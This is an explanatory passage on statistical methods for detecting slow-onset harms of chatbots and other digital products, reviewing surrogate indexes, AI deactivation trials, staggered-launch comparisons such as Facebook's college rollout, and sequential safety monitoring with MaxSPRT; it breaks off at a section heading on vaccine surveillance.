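If a product affects people by several routes, researchers need a surrogate for each. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine these surrogates into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method requires an older dataset that contains both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, and a new trial that records the same short-term measurements and who received the treatment.

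Researchers use the older data to learn how the short-term measurements predict the outcome. They then predict the outcome for each person in the new trial and compare the average prediction in the two groups. In the simplest version, this amounts to multiplying the trial's effect on each measurement by that measurement's link to the outcome and adding up the results.

Suppose older data link each extra point of loneliness to a rise of 2 percentage points in depression five years later, and each weekly hour lost with friends to a further rise of 0.5 percentage points. If a chatbot in a new trial raises loneliness by 0.3 points and reduces time with friends by one hour a week, the predicted rise in depression is (0.3 × 2) + (1 × 0.5), or 1.1 percentage points.

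Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program that a randomized trial had followed for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Without using that result, the researchers tried to predict it from the early results in Riverside and the records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

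| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true effect. The program's benefits faded, so assuming the early effect would last would have given an estimate almost twice the true effect.

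However, the prediction from one quarter was badly wrong and looked precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below 6.4. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the chance that the surrogates miss part of the effect. Athey and colleagues could tell that one quarter was too short and six were enough only because they had the nine-year results. Their test was also easier than predicting depression from loneliness would be, because the early quarters of employment were themselves part of the nine-year average.

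### Why new technology strains the method

The surrogate index depends on three assumptions. The trial groups must be alike at the start, which randomization ensures. The surrogates must together meet Prentice's condition. And the link between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in the older data as in the new trial, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases where unmeasured factors affect both the surrogates and the outcome.

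When Athey and colleagues dropped Prentice's condition and kept the other two assumptions, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4. Without that condition, the data could not show whether the program helped or harmed people.

Comparability is the assumption least likely to hold for chatbots. Data from before 2022 show what loneliness led to when people had only other people for company. If someone now feels less lonely because of a chatbot while losing touch with friends, the same loneliness score may predict a different long-term outcome. Checking this would require data on enough people who have used chatbots for five years, which would largely remove the need for a surrogate.

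Comparability failed in the job-training data too. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The prediction still held, probably because the gap was the same for both groups being compared in Riverside and so cancelled out. If a chatbot changed what a loneliness score means, it would do so only for its users, so the error would not cancel out when they were compared with non-users.

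Prentice's condition is also harder to meet when nobody knows what the harm is, because researchers can only add surrogates for harms they have thought of, such as effects on sleep, friendships and unaided writing.

Technology companies have a lot of practice with this problem, since most of their experiments last weeks but they care about results over a quarter or a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that changes rarely look good in the short run but turn out bad in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

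The exceptions resemble slow harms. Facebook once switched off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The size of an effect can also change. At the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

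The experts' reassurance about short-term results applies mainly to small changes in established products. They said these results may be a poor guide for new products and radical changes. Companies also tend to end obviously bad experiments early, so they have less evidence on whether short-term damage predicts long-term damage. These experiments mostly measure use and revenue, which could stay high for years if a chatbot made people dependent.

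Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are enough to check whether a surrogate works. An AI company could withhold a feature such as memory across chats from a small random group of users for several years, then compare their loneliness and use with those of users who had the feature. The results would become the older data needed to build the next surrogate index.

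### Two weeks without AI

Since those data don't exist yet, short trials can only measure the surrogates themselves. In one of the most informative trials, conducted for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

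Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That is a small effect, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero.

People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. The difference in how many people they dealt with each day grew over the two weeks. They didn't spend significantly more or less time working, and their emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly.

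The result is surprising because these people rarely used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking someone for help. In written answers, about 8% of the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as recipes. But 42% of the answers described little or no change in people's social lives.

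Two weeks after the trial, 442 participants answered another survey, and the two-week group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. The interval is wide (about 0.03 to 0.30), and the researchers used a different calculation on a smaller group, so this doesn't mean the effect had grown. It's also unclear whether the effect outlasted the break, because the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, although usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

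The missing answers are a more serious problem. About 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up, but only 66% of the one-day group did. If the people missing from the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the trial's estimate of the benefit of giving up AI would be too high. This would explain the whole 0.16 only if the missing people were almost half a standard deviation less lonely than the rest of their group, and the two-week group had no such gap. That seems unlikely, but a smaller gap could easily account for part of the effect.

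Money probably caused some of the uneven dropout. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The extra money might also have cheered people up or paid for an evening out. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to make them more sociable. But if money or expectations explained all of the results, we would expect people's emotional state to have improved as well.

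The payment of $40 a week to go without AI also excluded anyone who would have wanted more. Those people may be the most dependent on AI, so the trial provides little evidence about the users who most worry researchers.

OpenAI's grant paid the participants. The researchers say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The main finding is unwelcome for OpenAI, so the funding is a smaller concern than the dropout.

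### Does the effect build up over the years?

Giving up AI helped people more if they had older ChatGPT accounts. If the published coefficient of 0.109 is per standard deviation of account age, people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average became about 0.21 standard deviations less lonely, while people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer than average saw no benefit. A harm that grows over years of use would produce this pattern, so this is one of the few short-trial results that bear directly on slow harms.

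Years of use may not be the reason a break from AI helped people who opened accounts in 2022. Zhao and colleagues randomized who gave up AI, but participants had chosen for themselves when to start using it. Early users may have worked more with computers or had fewer colleagues around them, and a break might have helped such people just as much in their first month of use. The trial also did not include people who tried ChatGPT in 2022 and stopped using it.

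If the harm depended on total hours of use, we would also expect people who used AI more each day to benefit more. Daily use made no difference (a coefficient of 0.002). This is weak evidence against harm building up over time, because participants estimated their own hours and may have used ChatGPT much more or less in earlier years.

If people become less lonely after only two weeks without the chatbot, the cause may be a habit rather than lasting damage. Someone might gradually stop asking colleagues for help over three years, then start again within days of losing the chatbot. This would still be a slow-onset harm, but much less worrying than one that persists after people stop using the product.

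Repeating the trial with people who all started using ChatGPT in the same month could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign some of them to a two-week break after one year, then do the same with others after two and three years. If the benefit of the break kept growing, differences between early and late adopters could not explain it. Researchers would still need to account for people who left in the meantime and for changes in the product. For now, the result justifies running that trial, but it isn't good evidence that loneliness accumulates.

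### Adding a chatbot and taking one away

Other trials have asked people to use a chatbot rather than give one up. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose.

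On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks, but they also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. De Freitas also criticizes the lack of a group without AI. Nearly half of the participants already used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week, so for many of them the trial added little to their usual chatbot use.

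People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Accounting for starting scores doesn't rule this out, because someone having a bad month could have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more.

The randomized comparisons are more reliable, and one of them shows that the choice of surrogate can change which version of a product looks safer. For the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A company would reject the personal conversations if it judged them by loneliness and prefer them if it judged them by dependence. Nobody knows which measure better predicts how people will be doing in five years.

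Guingrich and Graziano did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with 183 people, a simple comparison of the two groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.10 that way would take about 3,100 people, so this result doesn't contradict the deactivation trial.

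The trials could also disagree without any being wrong, because starting to use a chatbot and stopping are different changes. Suppose people who have never used a chatbot score 40 on a loneliness scale. In their first month of use they score 39, because the chatbot is new and pleasant company. After four years of use they score 46, and if they then stop for two weeks they score 45.

If four years of chatbot use did six points of harm, and five of those points remained after people stopped, a trial that took the chatbot away after four years would find only one point of harm. A trial that gave people the chatbot for a month would find a benefit of one point. To measure all six points of harm, researchers would have to compare long-term users with similar people who never started.

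The same reasoning applies to lost skills. If someone's writing has got worse over three years of using a chatbot, two weeks without it probably won't restore their skill, so a deactivation trial might find no effect. The trial could even find that their work suffers without the chatbot, which would make the chatbot look helpful.

### Following companion users for a year

Observational studies can last longer than these trials. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being. Both patterns also held for using chatbots for companionship and for telling them personal things.

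Time spent with other people seemed to account for most of this link. Heavier users saw others less in person, and people who saw others less had lower well-being. This is consistent with the deactivation trial, in which people saw others more when they gave up AI.

Although the study lasted a year, its key comparison is between measurements taken at the same time, in the second survey. Once the researchers allowed for people's well-being at the start and their chatbot use a year later, use at the start had no significant direct link to later well-being. Later well-being was linked instead to use at the second survey, when the researchers also first measured time spent with other people. Someone who lost a partner between the two surveys might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same results. A third survey would help to show which change came first.

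The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for any they hadn't measured. The study therefore gives better grounds for testing time with other people as a surrogate than for concluding that companions reduce well-being.

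### Testing students after taking the tutor away

Researchers can measure some harms quickly by giving people a tool, taking it away and testing what they can do alone. Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023 and published it as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students attended four math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced problems, and then they took an exam without help.

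The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only books and notes, a second could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers and included teachers' advice on common mistakes.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI.

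Practice scores are a surrogate that a company could collect automatically, but here they moved in the opposite direction from learning. The students' own opinions were not much more reliable, since those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Only the unaided exam revealed the problem, and it did so within a single session.

The experiment shows that students learned less new material, but not whether experienced professionals such as doctors lose skills they already have. Each exam came straight after the practice, so we also don't know whether the gap would grow over several years or whether students would learn to use the chatbot better. The good result for the tutor suggests that product design matters and that findings about one chatbot may not apply to the next.

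Still, this comes closer than the deactivation trial to measuring harm that remains after people stop. The comparison group had never used AI in these lessons, and everyone worked without it in the exam, so any difference had to be a lasting effect of the earlier use. A school could run the same test after one, two and three years. Keeping a comparison group would be difficult, because few schools could withhold a popular tool from a random half of their students for that long, and many of those students would use it at home anyway.

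## Can uneven launches and withdrawals show what a product causes?

Companies often launch a product in some places before others. Limited computing capacity, local laws or a cautious launch plan may delay it by months in some countries. This creates a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine who gets the product first. Until the product reaches the later group, researchers can use that group to estimate what would have happened without it.

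### Comparing changes instead of levels

In a hypothetical example, a companion chatbot launches in Northtown a year before it reaches Southtown, and a survey measures how many adults in each town are seriously lonely at the start and end of that year.

| | Before the launch | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown (has the chatbot) | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| Southtown (still waiting) | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

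The method called difference-in-differences subtracts Southtown's change in loneliness from Northtown's. By the end of the year, loneliness has risen by 6 percentage points in Northtown and by 3 in Southtown, where nobody had the chatbot, so the method gives 6 − 3 = 3 points. The subtraction is needed because Southtown's rise suggests that loneliness could have risen in Northtown without the chatbot too. Comparing only the year-end levels would give 13 points, but 10 of those were there before the launch.

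Those 3 points are the chatbot's effect only if loneliness in Northtown would have risen by 3 points without it. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly. Researchers can check whether loneliness changed similarly in the two towns in the years before the launch. If it did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven.

The answer can also depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting level. In both towns, loneliness rose by 30% of its starting level. If a bad economy raised loneliness by 30% everywhere, Northtown would have reached 26% without the chatbot, and the chatbot would have had no effect. Both measures give the same answer when the towns start at the same level. Dean Eckles, in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, therefore finds these comparisons more credible when the groups look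 alike before the launch.

### Why growing harms mislead the standard method

Many launches happen in several stages, so researchers have more than two groups to compare. They usually analyze these launches with a regression that adjusts for lasting differences between places and for changes that affect every place at once. This works if the product has the same effect everywhere from the day it arrives. If the effect grows over time, the estimate can be badly wrong.

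In the next example, loneliness would stay at 10% in both cities without the product. The product adds 1 percentage point in the first year of use and a total of 3 points by the second.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early city (gets the product in year 1) | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Late city (gets the product in year 2) | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Between year 0 and year 1, loneliness rises by 1 point in the early city and not at all in the late city, so the comparison gives the right answer. Between year 1 and year 2, the late city gets the product, and the regression uses the early city as its control. Loneliness rises by 1 point in the late city and by 2 points in the early city, where the harm is still growing. The launch in the late city therefore appears to have reduced loneliness by 1 point.

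The regression averages the two comparisons, which have equal weight here, and the estimated effect is zero even though the product has harmed people in both cities. If the harm had reached 4 points in the second year, the estimate would have been −0.5, and the product would have looked protective. Slow harms grow over time by definition, so they are the kind this method is most likely to miss.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) describes estimators that avoid the problem. The best known come from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, Callaway and Sant'Anna, Sun and Abraham, and Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, all in 2020 or 2021. These estimators never use a group that already has the product as the control for a group that is just getting it. In the example, that leaves only the comparison between year 0 and year 1, which gives the correct first-year effect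 of 1 point. They can't estimate an effect for the second year, because by then everyone has the product.

### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it added colleges in stages, and students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

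Braghieri and colleagues combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses collected between 2000 and 2008 in a national survey of students' health. Because the survey had no questions about Facebook use, the researchers estimated the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college on all its students, including those who never joined.

After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. By the study's calculation, this is equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

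The figure of 0.085 comes from the standard regression, so it is probably too low if the harm grew with time. There is some evidence that it did. With the newer estimators, the effect increased over the first two semesters, while the standard regression showed a fairly flat effect. The newer estimators could not estimate the effect beyond two semesters because Facebook had reached almost every college by then.

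Braghieri and colleagues studied longer exposure by comparing students at the same college. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had been exposed to Facebook for more than three semesters and a freshman for only one. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. They estimate that five semesters of exposure raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32% and of being in therapy for depression by about 50%. Few studies of digital products have measured an effect that builds up over two and a half years.

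They also tested whether Facebook did harm by making students compare themselves with their peers. If it did, students with more reason to feel left out should have suffered more, and the effect was larger for those who lived off campus or had credit card debt. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. The researchers found no significant evidence that Facebook did harm by distracting students.

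If Facebook had only made students more willing to admit to problems, fewer should have skipped the questions on mental health, and more should have reported eating disorders, which also carry a stigma. But the share of missing answers didn't change, and reports of eating disorders didn't rise. These checks make it less likely that the result only reflects a change in reporting, though students who live off campus differ from others in many ways besides feeling left out.

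### The dispute over the comparison

Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, takes the study seriously but isn't convinced by it. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owner revealed only the semester in which each got Facebook, which left four groups of colleges to compare. The earliest included Harvard and other elite universities, and the last included many community colleges. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. As with Northtown and Southtown, groups that start at different levels may not change by the same amount.

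The result is also statistically significant only when both of these groups are included. Without the earliest one, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14. Eckles accepts that this drop could easily be due to chance.

In reply to a draft of Eckles's criticism, Braghieri and colleagues argued that leaving out the earliest group could make the estimate too low, because its students had been exposed the longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that if those students were more vulnerable to begin with, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same trend as everyone else's.

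The study found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, but Eckles points out that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out substantial divergence. The comparison of students at the same college is more convincing because it doesn't compare Harvard with a community college. It could still mislead if older students' mental health was getting worse relative to younger students' for some other reason. On balance, the study is good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, but its size is uncertain.

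The study came far too late to serve as an early warning. It appeared in 2022, 16 years after Facebook opened to the public and 14 years after the last survey it used. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had a social media account. The newer estimators explain part of the delay, but a simpler analysis would have been possible by 2008. The researchers also had to recover the launch dates of 675 colleges from archived copies of Facebook's front page, although Facebook must once have had a list. The result also describes a version of Facebook that no longer exists, which had no personalized feed and was used mostly on computers.

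### Eleven weeks without a writing tool

AI products have created a few natural experiments. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool in October 2023, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the control and collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024.

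The tool changed the petitions immediately. The typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and its language became about one and a half school grades harder. The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%. But they didn't attract more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), so there may have been no change.

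This comparison is stronger than the Facebook one in some respects. The countries had followed similar trends before the launch, Corpus and colleagues chose their main outcomes in advance, and the results held up when they added New Zealand and India as controls. They also did not use difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions, because it had followed different trends across the countries.

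They also had to leave out 26 weeks of potentially better data. Before the full launch, Change.org ran A/B tests that gave only some users the tool, but outsiders could not see which ones. If the company had assigned people at random and shared the list, researchers could have compared users within each country over a period more than twice as long.

Eleven weeks is long enough to see that petitions have become more alike, but not to see whether people who use the tool for years lose the ability to argue for a cause in their own words. Corpus and colleagues suggest that writers may feel less committed to a petition that AI wrote for them, but they could not test this. Their paper is dated September 2026, almost three years after Australia got the tool. By early 2026, some visitors to the home page could no longer start a petition without AI.

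### When users choose their own starting date

Most AI companions have no launch as useful to researchers as Change.org's, because anyone can download them at any time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used each person's own starting date. It looked at Reddit users who had written about "my Replika", referring to a popular companion chatbot, and compared their posts from the year before they first posted in a Replika forum with their posts from the year after.

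Matching people with similar earlier posts left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of between 5,657 and 6,770 people. One group posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants, and the third about neither. Classifiers then screened the posts for signs of distress. Relative to the comparison groups, posts expressing loneliness rose by 63% to 106% among Replika users, and posts expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 28% to 52%.

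Loneliness hardly rose among the Replika users. The published change is +0.03 for them and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups, so almost all of the difference comes from the comparison groups becoming less lonely.

The matching could have caused this. Suppose a non-user usually expresses loneliness in 1% of their posts, but 2% in a bad year. That year, the researchers match them with a Replika user who is always at 2%. The next year, the non-user returns to 1% and the Replika user stays at 2%. Replika then appears to have doubled how often the user expresses loneliness, even though it had no effect.

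The starting date is also uncertain, because people may have used Replika for months before posting about it. Some may have downloaded it because of a divorce or a death, which would make them lonelier with or without a chatbot. Everything they wrote in Replika forums falls in the second year by definition, and people in those forums discuss companionship and loneliness. Their language could therefore change because they had found a new place to talk about their feelings.

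Yuan and colleagues followed people for a year before and a year after they started using companions, much longer than the eleven weeks at Change.org. But a long period is of limited use when people choose when to start. The result is a reason to investigate companions, but it is much weaker evidence of causation than the Facebook study provides.

### Taking the companion away

Withdrawals have clearer dates than launches, since a company can remove a chatbot from all its users on the same day. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or changed an AI companion, including Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o.

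For 19 of these events, the researchers analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They projected the earlier trend forward and used forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that affected everyone. In a typical case, when the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, compared with about 6% for stress and 12% for suicidal expression, though the interval for suicidal expression just includes zero. Stress then began to fall. Reactions were stronger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as the model they were used to talking to.

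Some of this results from how the researchers chose the events. Unless users had lost access completely, they counted a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction, so changes that upset nobody are missing. The figures also describe forum posts, so if contented users stop posting after a shutdown and angry ones post more, the share of distressed posts will rise even if nobody's mental health has changed. Some changes also had no precise date, Do and colleagues add, because companies introduced them gradually or without an announcement.

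Withdrawals also differ from launches in that they measure the effect of losing a product. People who lose an AI companion may be distressed because they had become unhealthily dependent on it, or because it was good for them. They may recover within weeks, as people partly did from the stress, or find that they have lost touch with their friends. A study that stops after 14 days can't distinguish these possibilities. In the deactivation trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. That result doesn't contradict these findings, because the participants had agreed to stop and rarely used ChatGPT for company.

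An uneven withdrawal would be more informative. In late 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats but let adults continue. Researchers could compare users who were 17 at the time with those who had just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. They would have to be quick, because within a year all the 17-year-olds would be old enough to return.

### Doctors before and after AI

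The most direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four centers in Poland performed without this help after they had got used to it.

In the three months before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced. Higher detection rates reduce patients' risk of later bowel cancer and death.

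However, the study has only one of the two differences that the method needs. It compares the same centers before and after they introduced AI, but doesn't compare them with centers still waiting for it. If detection at similar centers without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, the effect of AI would be about 3 points instead of 6. The review lists seasonal changes and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Other doctors who have looked for a loss of skill after introducing AI have found none.

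The Polish result is a signal worth following up, partly because it is easy to test again. If a group of hospitals introduced AI on randomly chosen dates a few months apart, the hospitals still waiting would provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked. The result also suggests that a skill may begin to decline within months, which would make this harm much easier to detect than one that takes five years to appear.

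### When everyone has the product

All of these comparisons lose their unexposed group when the last group gets the product. If that happens within a year, researchers have only that year to compare exposed people with unexposed people. They can still compare the early group with the late one afterward, but they are then comparing, for example, five years of exposure with four.

In the earlier example, the product has ten million users and eventually harms 1 in 1,000 of them, with a median latency of five years. Suppose that half of them get it a year before the other half.

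| Years since the first launch | Cases caused in the early half | Cases caused in the late half | Gap | Typical chance variation in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 167 | 3 | 164 | 140 |
| 3 | 767 | 167 | 600 | 180 |
| 4 | 1,638 | 767 | 871 | 210 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,638 | 862 | 230 |

In the first year, the comparison is clean, but the product has caused almost no cases. By the fifth year, it has caused 2,500 cases in the early half, but the gap between the halves is only 862. Treating this gap as the whole effect would underestimate the harm by about two-thirds. If the late half had never received the product, the gap would have been 2,500.

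The gap of 600 in the third year is still well above chance, so even one year's head start can produce a useful signal if the comparison is fair. With a background rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, each half will have had about 15,000 unrelated cases by then. Anything else that raised those cases by 4% in the early half would produce the same gap.

For some harms, the gap disappears completely. If a chatbot makes 5% of its users dependent within two years and nobody after that, 5% of each half will be dependent by the end of the third year. A comparison then would find no difference, however harmful the dependence was.

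### Planning a launch as an experiment

A company that already plans to launch in stages can learn much more from the launch by choosing the order at random. Facebook expanded gradually, partly because it had too few servers, and it started with elite universities. If it had chosen the order by lottery, Harvard would have been as likely to be in the last group as in the first. Large differences between the groups would then have been unlikely, which would have made the parallel-trends assumption much easier to defend.

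A company could offer a study chatbot to 400 school districts by adding 100 randomly chosen ones each year. At the end of the third year, 100 districts would have had it for three years, 100 for two, 100 for one and 100 not at all. Researchers could compare each of the first three groups with the districts still waiting. This would give them separate estimates of the effects of one, two and three years of use, all measured at the same time.

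Randomizing whole districts makes sense because students affect each other. A student who never uses the chatbot may still see less of friends who do, and comparing students in the same classroom would miss that effect. But students in one district tend to resemble each other, so the comparison is less precise than randomizing the same number of students individually.

The last 100 districts would normally join in the fourth year. To detect a harm that takes five years to appear, the company would have to withhold the chatbot from some of them for longer. Withholding a single feature is easier than withholding a whole product.

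People in the waiting group may also turn to a rival product. Facebook had few close substitutes in 2004, but a student who can't use one chatbot today can easily use another. The experiment would then miss any harm that the two chatbots share, and comparisons of reports have the same problem. Researchers should therefore ask everyone in the study which AI products they use.

The company also needs to record when each group got each version, who took part in each test and when it reversed a change. These records take almost no effort to keep at the time. Without them, researchers had to search web archives for Facebook's launch dates, discard half a year of data from Change.org and guess from forum posts when people had started using Replika.

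Outcomes are harder to reconstruct than dates, so measurement has to begin before the launch. The Facebook study was possible only because colleges had been asking students the same questions about their mental health since 2000. Norway's national quality registry offers a similar advantage for colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses a measure from that registry, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

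For the study chatbot, every district could give students a writing task to do without help and ask them about loneliness and time with friends in the year before the first launch, then repeat both each year. The company should publish the main outcomes and the planned analysis in advance, so that it can't later choose whichever result looks best. Someone also has to review the results before each new group of districts joins. Otherwise, the students who are waiting will get the chatbot on schedule even if it has harmed those already using it.

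## How can the data be checked every week without constant false alarms?

Health records and chatbot logs grow every week, so an analyst who tests them once a year may find a harm months late. But testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, one test of a harmless product has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With 52 independent tests in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

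Weekly tests on accumulating data aren't independent, because the total in week 30 includes everything counted by week 29. This makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than it would be with independent tests, but it is still roughly 30% over the year if the same amount of data arrives each week. An analyst who watched 20 possible harms this way could expect false alarms for about six of them in a year, even if the product were harmless.

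Sequential testing lets analysts check growing data repeatedly while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm fixed, usually at 5%. It does this by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would.

### Twenty cases where ten were expected

The best-known version for safety monitoring is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Before monitoring starts, the analyst chooses the overall risk of a false alarm and a stopping point, which is a number of expected cases rather than a date. Each week, the analyst works out how many cases the background rate would produce among the people exposed so far (E) and counts the cases that have occurred (O). If O is greater than E, the log-likelihood ratio is:

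O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

If the observed number of cases, O, is no larger than the expected number, E, the log-likelihood ratio is zero. Suppose E is 10 and O is 20. The log-likelihood ratio is then 20 × ln(2) − 10, or about 3.86. Undoing the logarithm gives about 48, so 20 cases are about 48 times as likely if the product doubles the risk as they are if it has no effect.

The analyst compares the ratio with a threshold fixed in advance. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact thresholds for an overall false-alarm risk of 5%.

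| Monitoring stops at | Threshold | Is 3.863 a signal? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 expected cases | 3.628 | Yes |
| 60 expected cases | 3.856 | Yes, barely |
| 80 expected cases | 3.911 | No |

The threshold is higher for longer monitoring because there are more opportunities for a false alarm. In the plan that stops at 20 expected cases, 19 cases would not have been enough to raise an alarm. A single test at the same point would have needed only 16, four fewer than the weekly checks required.

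That plan detects a doubling of the risk 92% of the time, on average after about seven expected cases. It detects a 50% increase only 45% of the time. Continuing to 200 expected cases makes detection almost certain, but the average wait rises to 33 expected cases.

The test can also react too quickly. In the first days, when fewer than 0.01 cases are expected, a single case is enough for a signal. Kulldorff and Silva suggest setting a minimum of three to six cases. Ruling out alarms based on one or two cases leaves more of the allowed 5% false-alarm probability for later, so the test can use a lower threshold. With a minimum of three cases, the plan detects a doubled risk slightly more often and slightly sooner.

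### Weekly checks on American vaccines

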